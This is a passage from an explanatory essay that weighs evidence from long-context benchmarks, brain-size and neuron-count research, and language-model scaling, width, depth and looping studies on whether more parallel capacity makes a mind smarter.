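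Most real decisions fall between these cases. One report might show that two of the scouts had talked to each other, so their agreement counts for less. Ten reports contain 45 pairs and 120 groups of three that could interact this way. Attention can compare all the pairs at once, but the number of possible groups of any size doubles with each additional report, and for fifty reports it is over a quadrillion. A wider input lets a model notice more of these connections, but the model can't check every possible group.

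### Finding one fact and combining many

Tests of long inputs show a similar divide. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its new model, GPT-4.1, could find a single inserted sentence anywhere in a million-token text. The model did much worse on Graphwalks, which fills the input with a list of connections between points and asks which points are a certain number of steps from a given start. It scored 62% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 19% on longer ones. The second step in such a search depends on the first, as with the coded messages. Reasoning before answering didn't fully solve the problem, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also scored 62% on the shorter inputs.

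Even finding one fact gets harder if the question and the text use different words. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, which character had been to Dresden when the text said only that someone lived next to the Semper Opera House. The model had to connect the opera house with the city to recognise the sentence as relevant. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens.

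Models also had trouble combining many independent facts, which should be the easy case for a wide input. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) gave models long collections of short items and asked questions about the whole collection, such as which category was most common. Each item was easy to classify and counting is highly parallel, so the task didn't require much serial depth in principle. Yet GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% with inputs of 128,000 tokens, even though those inputs contained all the facts they needed.

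Longer inputs can also worsen performance on their own. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on mathematics, programming and questions about texts. Accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could repeat all the relevant information perfectly. It still fell when the added text was only blank space. The effect isn't universal, since irrelevant code didn't worsen Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance in Gu and colleagues' experiment.

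Newer models retrieve facts much better. In February 2026, Anthropic reported results on a test in which a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a text of up to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than five months earlier. This rapid progress suggests that much of the earlier weakness came from training rather than a fixed limit of attention. But the test mainly measures retrieval, so it is weaker evidence that models have become equally good at combining what they find.

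Developers often get better results by giving a model less to consider at once. Kimi K2.5's context management did this for a single agent. OpenAI's gene study gave each agent one gene, which kept each agent's input small while the system as a whole still covered many genes.

Du and colleagues found a similar remedy for a single model. They told it to copy out the relevant facts before solving the problem, which turned a long input into a short one and improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4%. The model works from its own notes, as a person with a small working memory would, and writing them adds serial depth.

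## Brain size and intelligence

Brains are another test of whether breadth makes a mind smarter, because they vary widely in size and their neurons work in parallel. Sotala's premise that brain size correlates with intelligence rests on one study each of rats, humans and other species. The premise supports the conclusion about parallel power only if brain size affects intelligence, and does so through parallelism rather than something else that changes with brain size.

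### The three studies

Britt Anderson (1993) gave a small group of laboratory rats several tests, including tests of reasoning and attention to novelty. Rats that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so Anderson could summarise the results in a single general score, as psychologists do for people. Rats with higher scores also tended to have heavier brains. Anderson was cautious about the findings and ended the paper's title with the question "intelligence?" Correlations in small groups are very imprecise. If a study of 20 animals finds a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.77.

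Michael McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis pooled 37 samples, with a total of 1,530 people, in which brain volume was measured by scans of living people. Most of the samples had fewer than 100 people. The average correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.29, or 0.33 after correcting for samples that covered a narrower range of intelligence than the general population.

Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) compared brain size with a ranking of about two dozen groups of primates by cognitive ability, taken from an earlier analysis of experiments in many laboratories. Absolute brain size predicted the ranking better than brain size relative to the body did, and the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, predicted it no better than the size of the whole brain. The ranking combines different tests under different conditions, and closely related primates aren't fully independent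 cases. The study also covers only primates, so it can't support a claim about species in general.

### The correlation in humans

IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If brain volume and IQ have a correlation of *r*, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has a predicted IQ that is

15*r*

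points above average. McDaniel's corrected figure of 0.33 therefore implies a difference of 5 points. With a correlation of 0.24, the difference is 3.6 points.

With a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ, so it is a poor predictor of an individual's IQ. Among people with the same brain volume, IQ would still have a standard deviation of 14.6, compared with 15 in the whole population. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

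Estimates of the correlation between brain size and intelligence have fallen since researchers began to use MRI scans. The first MRI study, by Willerman and colleagues in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. They had chosen students with either high or low scores on entrance tests, which inflates a correlation. Most later studies with more people found weaker correlations. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015) covered over 8,000 people and reported a correlation of 0.24.

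Part of the fall comes from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report striking results more often than weak ones. Suppose the true correlation is 0.24 and many teams each study 40 people. A correlation must reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, which happens in about a third of the studies. If only those studies are published, their average correlation is about 0.40. Weaker correlations can reach significance in larger studies, so the published average falls as studies grow, even if the true correlation stays the same.

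The data from 2015 fit this explanation. In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) point out that published correlations averaged 0.30, while those that researchers had left out of their papers or never published averaged only 0.17. To avoid this problem, they registered their own analysis plan in advance and applied it to 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study. After controlling for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test.

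That test was rather unreliable, since people's scores on different occasions had a correlation of only 0.60 to 0.69. Random errors in test scores weaken their correlation with other measures. After correcting for these errors, Nave and colleagues estimated a correlation of up to 0.25. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019) instead combined four tests into one measure of general intelligence and found a correlation of 0.28, according to the review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021).

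In the largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people, or 0.29 with a correction like McDaniel's. Because meta-analyses of the same question had disagreed, they also tried 432 reasonable combinations of samples and methods, which gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

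| Analysis | People | Correlation (corrected) | IQ points per standard deviation (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willerman and colleagues, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 | 7.7 |
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.29 (0.33) | 4.4 (5.0) |
| *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, 2015 | 8,036 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| Nave and colleagues, 2019 | 13,608 | 0.19 (0.25) | 2.9 (3.8) |
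| *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, 2019 | 18,426 | 0.28 | 4.1 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022, healthy people | 23,403 | 0.24 (0.29) | 3.6 (4.4) |

The last three rows aren't independent, since all of them include people from UK Biobank.

Pietschnig and colleagues still found signs of publication bias. Two of their methods estimated how many weak results were missing and lowered the correlation to 0.20 or 0.21, while others left it almost unchanged. The team concludes that 0.24 is an upper limit for the true value. That seems too strong, because poor intelligence tests lower the measured correlation. In their data, the correlation was 0.31 for the tests that best measure general intelligence and 0.19 for the next best group. A true correlation between 0.2 and 0.3 fits most of the evidence.

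### Whether size is a cause

People with larger brains may have had better food, health care or schools as children, and these could raise intelligence independently of brain size. Learning may also change the brain. Nave and colleagues tested some of these explanations. Controlling for genetic ancestry, which in Britain is related to where and how people live, lowered the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.19. Controlling for birthplace and neighbourhood poverty instead gave the same result. They acknowledge they can't rule out causes they didn't measure, or an effect of intelligence on the brain.

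Comparing siblings removes many of these differences, because siblings usually grow up in the same home. In 2000, Schoenemann and colleagues compared 36 pairs of sisters and found that the sister with the larger brain did not tend to score higher on general intelligence. With so few pairs, however, the margin of error was about 0.3, as large as the correlation they were looking for.

Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study. Within families, the correlation was 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. It was 0.19 in another 2,698 people for whom they had head circumference instead of brain volume. These figures are somewhat lower than the corrected correlations among unrelated people, so family background may explain part of the relationship, but probably not most of it.

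Siblings still differ in their genes, and a gene could enlarge the brain and separately improve how it works. Brain anatomy and cognitive performance are both highly heritable, and Nave and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of about 0.3 between them. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, also found that the two share some genes. Shared genes alone don't show whether a larger brain causes better cognitive performance.

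If brain size affects intelligence, genes that enlarge the brain should also tend to raise intelligence. But many genes that raise intelligence should have no effect on brain size, because intelligence has other causes too. Lee and colleagues tested for this asymmetry and found it. However, they used years of education as a stand-in for intelligence, and their method relies on assumptions about how genes act.

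Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) tested more directly whether brain size affects intelligence by breeding guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9%, and females from the large-brained group did better at learning to tell two symbols from four. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Selective breeding can change other traits along with brain size, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of size. Still, together with the sibling studies, it makes a modest causal effect likely.

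Comparing the sexes gives evidence against brain size playing a larger role in intelligence. In UK Biobank, men's brains were on average about 1.6 standard deviations larger than women's (a correlation of 0.62 between sex and brain volume). Within each sex, Nave and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15 between brain volume and reasoning. If the same relationship held between the sexes, men would score almost 4 IQ points higher, or more after correcting for the unreliable test, but the differences on all the cognitive tests were small. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* also describes the sex difference in average intelligence as very small or absent.

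Men also have more neurons, so tighter packing of neurons in women's brains doesn't explain this. In 94 brains examined after death, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) found that women had about 16% fewer neurons in the neocortex than men. Something else must compensate, and Nave and colleagues suggest women's thicker cortex as one possibility. A 16% difference in neuron count can evidently have little or no effect on average intelligence if other features of the brain differ too.

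### Elephants, whales, crows and parrots

Absolute size works well as a predictor among primates but badly across all animals. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, and a sperm whale's about five times as much. One could argue that large animals need large brains merely to run their bodies. Harry Jerison therefore proposed the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for a mammal of its weight. With both weights in grams, it is

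EQ = brain weight / (0.12 × body weight^(2/3)).

A human with a brain of 1,350 grams and a body of 65 kilograms has an EQ of about 7, while an elephant's is a little over 1. But the quotient gives odd results among primates. A capuchin monkey with a 70-gram brain and a 3-kilogram body has an EQ of 2.8, while a gorilla with a 500-gram brain and a 120-kilogram body has an EQ of only 1.7. Gorillas generally do better than capuchins on cognitive tests, and cases like this led Deaner and colleagues to prefer absolute brain size.

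The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. She dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid, counts the cell nuclei in a small sample, and calculates the total from that. She and her colleagues found that brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains grow, so a large rodent brain has fewer neurons than its size would suggest. In primates, neurons stay about the same size. Bird brains are even more densely packed with neurons.

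| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex, or in its counterpart in birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Capybara, a large rodent | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
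| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Neuron counts explain some of the cases that brain size does not. The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for its role in movement. The elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as a human cortex. A macaw's brain weighs a quarter as much as a rhesus monkey's but has slightly more neurons in the part that functions like a cortex, which makes the intelligence of small-headed birds such as parrots and crows less surprising.

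Even so, neuron counts don't explain everything. In 2014, MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, and those with larger brains generally did better. One task was to get food from a transparent tube by reaching around to its open end instead of pushing against the front. Two years later, Kabadayi and colleagues gave the same task to ravens, which did as well as chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain weighs more than 25 times as much as a raven's, and its cortex has several times as many neurons as the raven's counterpart. But this is only one simple skill, and ravens may not match chimpanzees on others.

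Whales are a more serious problem for the theory. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human. Herculano-Houzel doubts such figures and expects whales to have far fewer, because neurons are sparse in other large brains. If the high count is right, having more cortical neurons than a human isn't enough for human-like intelligence. But pilot whales' intelligence is hard to judge, since they have no hands and few researchers can test them in a laboratory.

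### From size to parallel power

Neuron count suits Sotala's argument better than brain weight does, because neurons are the brain's closest equivalent to processors. But a larger human brain doesn't necessarily have proportionally more neurons, and its neurons may differ in other ways.

In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues examined living pyramidal cells, the main type of neuron in the cortex, from 46 people. Surgeons had removed the tissue to reach tumours or the source of epileptic seizures deeper in the brain. The researchers measured the cells' dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. In the 25 people with complete reconstructions, total dendrite length correlated with IQ at 0.51. People with longer dendrites also had a thicker cortex in that part of the brain. Some of the extra volume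 in a larger cortex may therefore come from larger neurons, not additional ones.

The neurons also differed in speed. When a neuron fires repeatedly, its later electrical pulses rise more slowly than the first. In people with an IQ above 100, later pulses kept 84% of the original speed, compared with 74% in the others. Computer models of the reconstructed cells suggested that longer dendrites are part of the reason. In the models, the largest neurons could follow signals changing 400 to 500 times a second, while small ones could follow only about 200.

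Longer dendrites have room for more connections, so each neuron can combine more inputs at once, much like the parallel consideration Sotala describes. But faster pulses improve each neuron's timing without changing how many neurons work in parallel. If both matter, higher intelligence comes partly from better individual neurons.

The evidence is thin, however. The patients had an average IQ of about 90, and Goriounova and colleagues had only two or three neurons from a typical patient. They report that the tissue looked healthy and that the patients' medical history didn't explain the results. But with 25 people, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.75. Willerman's study of 40 students also found a correlation of 0.51 for brain volume, and later research cut that estimate roughly in half.

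Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, studied far more people but used a much less direct measure. They scanned 259 people with a type of MRI that tracks how water moves through tissue, then estimated from the scans how densely dendrites and other nerve fibres fill the cortex and how much they branch. They repeated the analysis on 498 people from the Human Connectome Project. In both groups, people who did better on a reasoning test tended to have larger cortices, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.19. But they also tended to have less densely packed fibres (−0.13 and −0.10) and fibres that spread in fewer directions (−0.21 and −0.15).

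Genç and colleagues interpret this as a sign of efficiency. During childhood and adolescence, the brain forms many connections and then removes about half of them. Too many connections can make it harder to separate signals from noise. If they are right, a better brain has more tissue and sparser wiring, and adding connections everywhere would be the wrong way to improve it.

The two studies seem to contradict each other, since one links intelligence to longer dendrites and the other to sparser ones. Goriounova and colleagues suggest that larger neurons lie further apart, so tissue can be less dense even though each neuron has longer branches. That could explain the density results. It is a less convincing explanation for the branching results, because the high-IQ patients in their study had neurons with more branch points, while the scans in the other study suggested less branching. The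 studies used different methods and examined mostly different parts of the brain, so they may not have measured the same thing.

Comparisons between species have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because human brains differ from mouse brains in more than the number of neurons. According to the review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* (2019), human pyramidal neurons have dendrites about three times as large as those of rodents and macaques, and twice as many connections as those of rodents. Human connections also recover from use three to four times as fast as rodent connections, and can transmit information up to nine times as fast as mouse connections.

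Larger brains may have more serial depth as well as more breadth. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas estimates that early mammals had about 20 distinct cortical areas and that humans have about 200. Some of these areas work in parallel, while others process the output of earlier ones. In 1991, Felleman and Van Essen arranged 32 areas involved in macaque vision into a hierarchy with ten cortical levels. If evolution added levels as brains grew, comparing a small brain with a large one doesn't separate the effects of depth and breadth. The same problem arises when comparing two language models if the larger one also has more layers.

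Wiring limits how much a brain can gain from adding neurons that work in parallel. If every neuron were connected to every other, ten times as many neurons would need a hundred times as many connections. In larger brains, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others, but the wiring still takes up a growing share of the brain. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) found that across mammals, the volume of white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance fibres, grows as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23, so a brain with ten times as much grey matter has about 17 times as much white matter. Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain, which slows any thought that depends on several distant areas in turn.

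Time to learn is another confounding factor. Great apes have larger brains than most monkeys, but they also grow up more slowly and spend more years learning from their mothers and others in the group. Humans take longer still. Some of the advantage of large-brained species on cognitive tests may therefore come from longer training. Adding processors to a digital mind that has already finished learning would not give it the new specialised areas or the years of experience that usually come with a larger brain.

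In UK Biobank, brain volume had a correlation of 0.19 with reasoning, 0.11 with memory for digits, and −0.02 with reaction time, the last of which was not statistically significant. These results fit the idea that larger brains improve reasoning more than response speed. The lower correlation for memory is only weak evidence against working memory (how much people can hold in mind at once) as the main link between brain size and intelligence, because the memory test was less reliable. The results also don't show whether parallelism is what makes the reasoning better.

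A hardware upgrade would also be far larger than the differences in brain size behind the human correlation. In Nave and colleagues' data, one standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 140 cubic centimetres, about a tenth of the brain, and an extra 100 cubic centimetres predicts about 2 more IQ points. A linear estimate that doubling a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres would add about 30 points is unreliable, because the relationship already appeared to weaken or disappear among people with the smallest and largest brains in the study. The correlation is even less informative about a tenfold increase in processors.

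## Model size and ability

Developers choose the size of a language model before they train it, which nobody can do with a brain. A model's size is its number of parameters, the nearest artificial counterpart to brain size, although a parameter is more like a connection between two neurons than like a neuron. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the hardware does most of them in parallel.

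A layer has about 12*d*² parameters, where *d* is its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Doubling the width quadruples a model's parameters, and the extra multiplications run in parallel with the existing ones. Quadrupling the number of layers has the same effect on size, but it makes the sequence of steps from question to answer about four times as long, because each layer needs the output of the one below.

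Developers usually make larger models both wider and deeper. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) describes keeping the ratio of width to number of layers fixed as a common strategy. The number of parameters then grows with the cube of the number of layers, so a model with ten times as many parameters is about 2.2 times as wide and 2.2 times as deep. Small and large models therefore normally differ in both width and serial depth, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two.

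### What a larger model gains

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve with size in a regular way. They measured loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the effects of size and training text into one formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*T*^β.

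*N* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. The other constants come from experiments.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted the formula to ordinary transformers and got *E* = 1.56, *A* = 58, α = 0.251, *B* = 150 and β = 0.267. All of these models had 20 layers, so the larger ones were only wider. That makes the fit unusually useful here, because it separates the effect of width from that of depth. With these constants, the formula gives:

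| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 2.62 | 7.3% |
| 1 billion | 2 billion | 2.37 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 2.23 | 10.7% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.15 | 11.7% |

Each tenfold increase in size divides the second term of the formula by about 1.8, so the gains shrink. The two models in the last two rows take the same training computation, and the smaller one, trained on more text, does better. This is Hoffmann's best-known point, though both rows go beyond the range of the main experiment. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers should increase size and text at about the same rate, and practitioners turned this into a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

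The first three rows support the strongest version of Sotala's argument. With the same training text and number of layers, a wider model makes better predictions in a single pass. But better predictions aren't necessarily better reasoning, and a wider model can also store more of its training text.

According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), scaling laws still guide how developers train their flagship models. But developers deliberately train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model uses less compute each time it runs. Roberts and colleagues extended the scaling laws to repeated sampling. The compute for one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model is enough for 70 passes through a 1-billion-parameter model. If the small model can use all 70 for separate attempts, the best choice shifts to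 much smaller models trained on much more text.

This suggests that many attempts by a narrow model can be more effective than one attempt by a wide model. However, the models in the study had at most 901 million parameters and worked on simple tasks. The study also measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so the advantage depends on having a good verifier to identify the correct attempt.

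### Storage without more computation

Many large models now use a design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Inkling Small, a model from Thinking Machines, has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for any one token, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. Adding experts lets a model store more of what it learns with almost no extra computation per token.

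The extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model mainly help it recall facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while parameters used per token explained 41%. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) had found that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning.

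Reasoning depends more on how much the model computes for each token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared models that ran different numbers of experts per token. Models that ran more experts reasoned better, even when the models predicted text equally well. A token's experts run in parallel, so running more of them adds computation without adding layers. Of the evidence on model size, this comes closest to showing that parallel computation improves a line of reasoning, apart from storage and depth. However, the models that ran more experts also used more computation during training, so some of the benefit may come from better learning.

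A result from Meta seems to point the other way. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) found that models using 0.3 billion parameters per token could beat an ordinary model with 1 billion, both on reasoning and overall. But counting all their experts, these models had at least about 1.3 billion parameters, and because the comparison held training compute equal, they were trained on about three times as much text. The extra parameters and text may have made up for the narrower computation.

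### Width against layers at equal size

Kaplan's team reported that a model's shape matters little as long as its total size stays the same. Others disagreed, as *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Yoav Levine and colleagues derived in 2020 that the best number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the width, while Yi Tay and colleagues found in 2021 that deep, narrow models did better on practical tasks even when their loss was similar.

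Two recent experiments appear to contradict each other:

- *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared two models with about 1 billion parameters each. The one with 36 layers was consistently better than a wider one with 9.
- *The Depth Delusion* (2026) compared two models with about 7 billion. The one with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.30, against 2.42 for a narrower one with 64.

Both can be right if nine layers are too few and 64 are too many. *The Depth Delusion* recommends that developers with ten times the computation make a model 2.2 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep.

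Late layers may contribute little because each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total. The total grows from layer to layer, so later layers change it by a smaller and smaller fraction. Researchers call this the curse of depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also found that language models use the same depth however many steps a problem needs. This isn't inevitable, since small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more of their layers for longer calculations.

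*Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) found that width could substitute for depth on questions about small networks of 50 or 100 points, even though these questions involve several dependent steps. Every model had 100,000 parameters, but the shapes ranged from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. Accuracy was about the same for all of them, and the wide models ran faster, perhaps because graphics chips can work on a whole layer at once but not on successive layers. Substitution is harder on larger inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a model with a fixed number of layers would have to become drastically wider as inputs grow to solve problems outside TC0.

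Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, found a much larger effect of depth. They trained transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. On the longest sums, a 12-layer model was always right, a three-layer model was right 61% of the time, and a one-layer model was almost never right. The smaller models were as wide as the 12-layer one, so they had fewer parameters as well as fewer layers, and either difference could explain their lower accuracy.

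### Running the same layers again

Saunshi and colleagues separated the two explanations with looped transformers, which send a token's numbers through the same layers several times before producing an output. Looping adds serial depth but no parameters. A single layer trained to run 12 times added 32 numbers correctly 99.6% of the time, with a twelfth of the parameters of the 12-layer model, so the small model had lacked depth. A wide and shallow network could add the numbers in principle, but training didn't produce one here, much as it fails to for parity.

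They then trained ordinary language models, the largest with 24 layers and 1 billion parameters, and compared average scores on several kinds of test:

| Test | 4 layers | 4 layers, run 6 times | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a given text | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning exercises | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

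Looping closed about half the gap on facts and three quarters of the gap on word problems. On the simple exercises, which involve tracking the values of variables, the looped model beat a model with six times as many distinct layers.

Running a layer six times takes as much computation as running six layers once, so replacing separate layers with a looped one doesn't save computation. Schwethelm and colleagues measured how many separate layers a repeated one is worth, keeping the computation and the number of successive layers equal. They found that a block of layers run *r* times is worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks, so four runs are worth 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters therefore matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with 1 billion. They found no consistent difference in reasoning between looped and ordinary models.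 Their models were small and trained on little text, so this result weakens the case that looping especially helps reasoning, but doesn't refute it.

Meta's experiment is larger and fits Saunshi's results better. Chen and colleagues trained a looped mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one about twice its size, using the same amount of training compute. With four loops, the smaller model solved 41.5% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM-8K, compared with 42.9% for the larger one. On trivia questions, it scored 27% against the larger model's 40%. Its arithmetic score rose from 30% with two loops to 41% with three, then stayed there. Chen and colleagues conclude that looping can replace only a limited number of parameters, though more experts raise the limit, perhaps because the router can pick different ones on each loop.

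Looping resembles a chain of thought because both feed results back through the same layers. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can imitate a chain of thought with as many loops as the chain has steps. It can often use far fewer, because each loop updates all the tokens at once, while a chain of thought adds one token at a time. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows that the number of loops grows with the depth of a calculation, while the number of chain-of-thought steps grows with its total work. To add 1,024 numbers in pairs, a looped transformer needs on the order of ten loops, and a chain of thought needs on the order of a thousand steps.

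A looped transformer must fit all its intermediate results into a fixed amount of space, while a chain of thought gets more room with every token. A chain of thought can also make random choices. Xu and Sato prove, under an unproved but plausible assumption, that this lets it estimate the number of solutions to some problems that a looped transformer can't handle in a reasonable number of loops.

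### Thinking time against size

If thinking adds depth, it should be able to replace some layers. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tested this by letting a model take one extra internal step, a "thought token". In models of two sizes, that step gave 83% and 95% of the improvement in prediction that came from doubling the number of layers. The model with the extra step had about 48% fewer parameters than the deeper one and took about as long to run.

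More steps helped only if the model had trained with them. A model trained with at most one thought token predicted text worse with four than with none. The overthinking that Ghosal and colleagues found in larger models is a similar limit.

Thinking can be worth more than a doubling in size. *ThinkQE* (2025) used models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to improve search queries:

- The smaller model scored 29.8 without thinking and took 3.7 seconds per query.
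- The larger one scored 30.4 without thinking and took 7.9 seconds.
- The smaller one with thinking scored 32.5 and took 15.4 seconds.

Enabling thinking improved the score more than four times as much as switching to the larger model, but it also took about twice as long. With thinking enabled in both models, the larger one was only 0.4 points ahead.

*GIM* (2026) measured how much leading models improve when their thinking level is raised from low to high. Six models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 on a logarithmic scale of ability, roughly enough to raise the chance of solving a problem from 50% to between 65% and 72%. That gain is about as large as the difference between two leading models. Companies don't publish how large these models are, so the result can't show exactly how much additional thinking matches a given increase in size.

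A larger model is a poor substitute for more reasoning on tasks with many steps, such as Sinha and colleagues' running sums. If a question depends on an obscure fact that a small model never stored, more reasoning is an equally poor substitute for size.

### Small models that beat larger ones

Newer models often do better than much larger old ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) estimates how many parameters an older design would need to match each new open model. It finds that the highest ability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase per year.

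An extreme case is VibeThinker-3B, which Sina released in 2026. It has 3 billion parameters, yet on competition mathematics it performs about as well as models 200 to 333 times as large, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. It also solved 123 of 128 programming contest problems on the first try, and it can't have memorised the answers because the contests took place after its training ended. Sina got these results by training an existing Alibaba model further on reasoning. Presumably the model does so well partly because it reasons at length before it answers, and the extra steps can make up for its small size.

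The same model does much worse on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions require scientific knowledge. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reported that the model's 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor scored 20 to 40 points below the leading models on GPQA. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) proposes that reasoning with checkable answers fits into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many.

Li's results support this. Across 100 open models, knowledge of obscure facts didn't increase measurably over time for a given size, although the densing law predicts a clear rise. A model can store roughly two to four bits per parameter, and a fact such as the year a small museum opened can't be derived from other facts, whatever the training method. The number of parameters therefore sets a firm limit on knowledge, but a much looser one on reasoning.

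Total parameter counts make some of these comparisons look more dramatic than they are. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model beat a predecessor with 397 billion parameters on most programming tests, scoring 59.3 to 52.5 on one of them. But the predecessor was a mixture of experts that used only 17 billion parameters per token, while the new model uses all 27 billion and so does more parallel computation for each token.

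Size still matters among models of the same generation. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) gives that model 11 points on a general index, against 6 for a Meta model with 30 billion parameters. Another new model, which has 36 billion parameters and uses 1.4 times as many per token as MiniCPM5, scores 14.

Data and training methods can also matter more than design. Chen and colleagues at New York University and Q Labs built a model with 7.4 billion parameters that gained layers during training. It matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 2020 with about a twentieth of the training computation. But they calculate that an ordinary transformer trained with their methods would need only 1.8 times as much computation as the new design. Most of the twentyfold saving must therefore come from other improvements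 since 2020.

### Models compared with brains

Cause and effect are much clearer in models than in brains. To find out whether brain size matters, researchers had to compare siblings or breed guppies, and other differences could still explain part of the result. Schwethelm and colleagues could make networks wider without adding layers. The wider networks were trained on less text because each comparison held computation fixed, but the fitted formula separates the effects of size and text.

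Outside such experiments, the effect of size is again hard to separate from the effects of training data and depth. A developer who follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, and usually gives it more layers too. Large-brained species likewise have more cortical areas and more years to learn.

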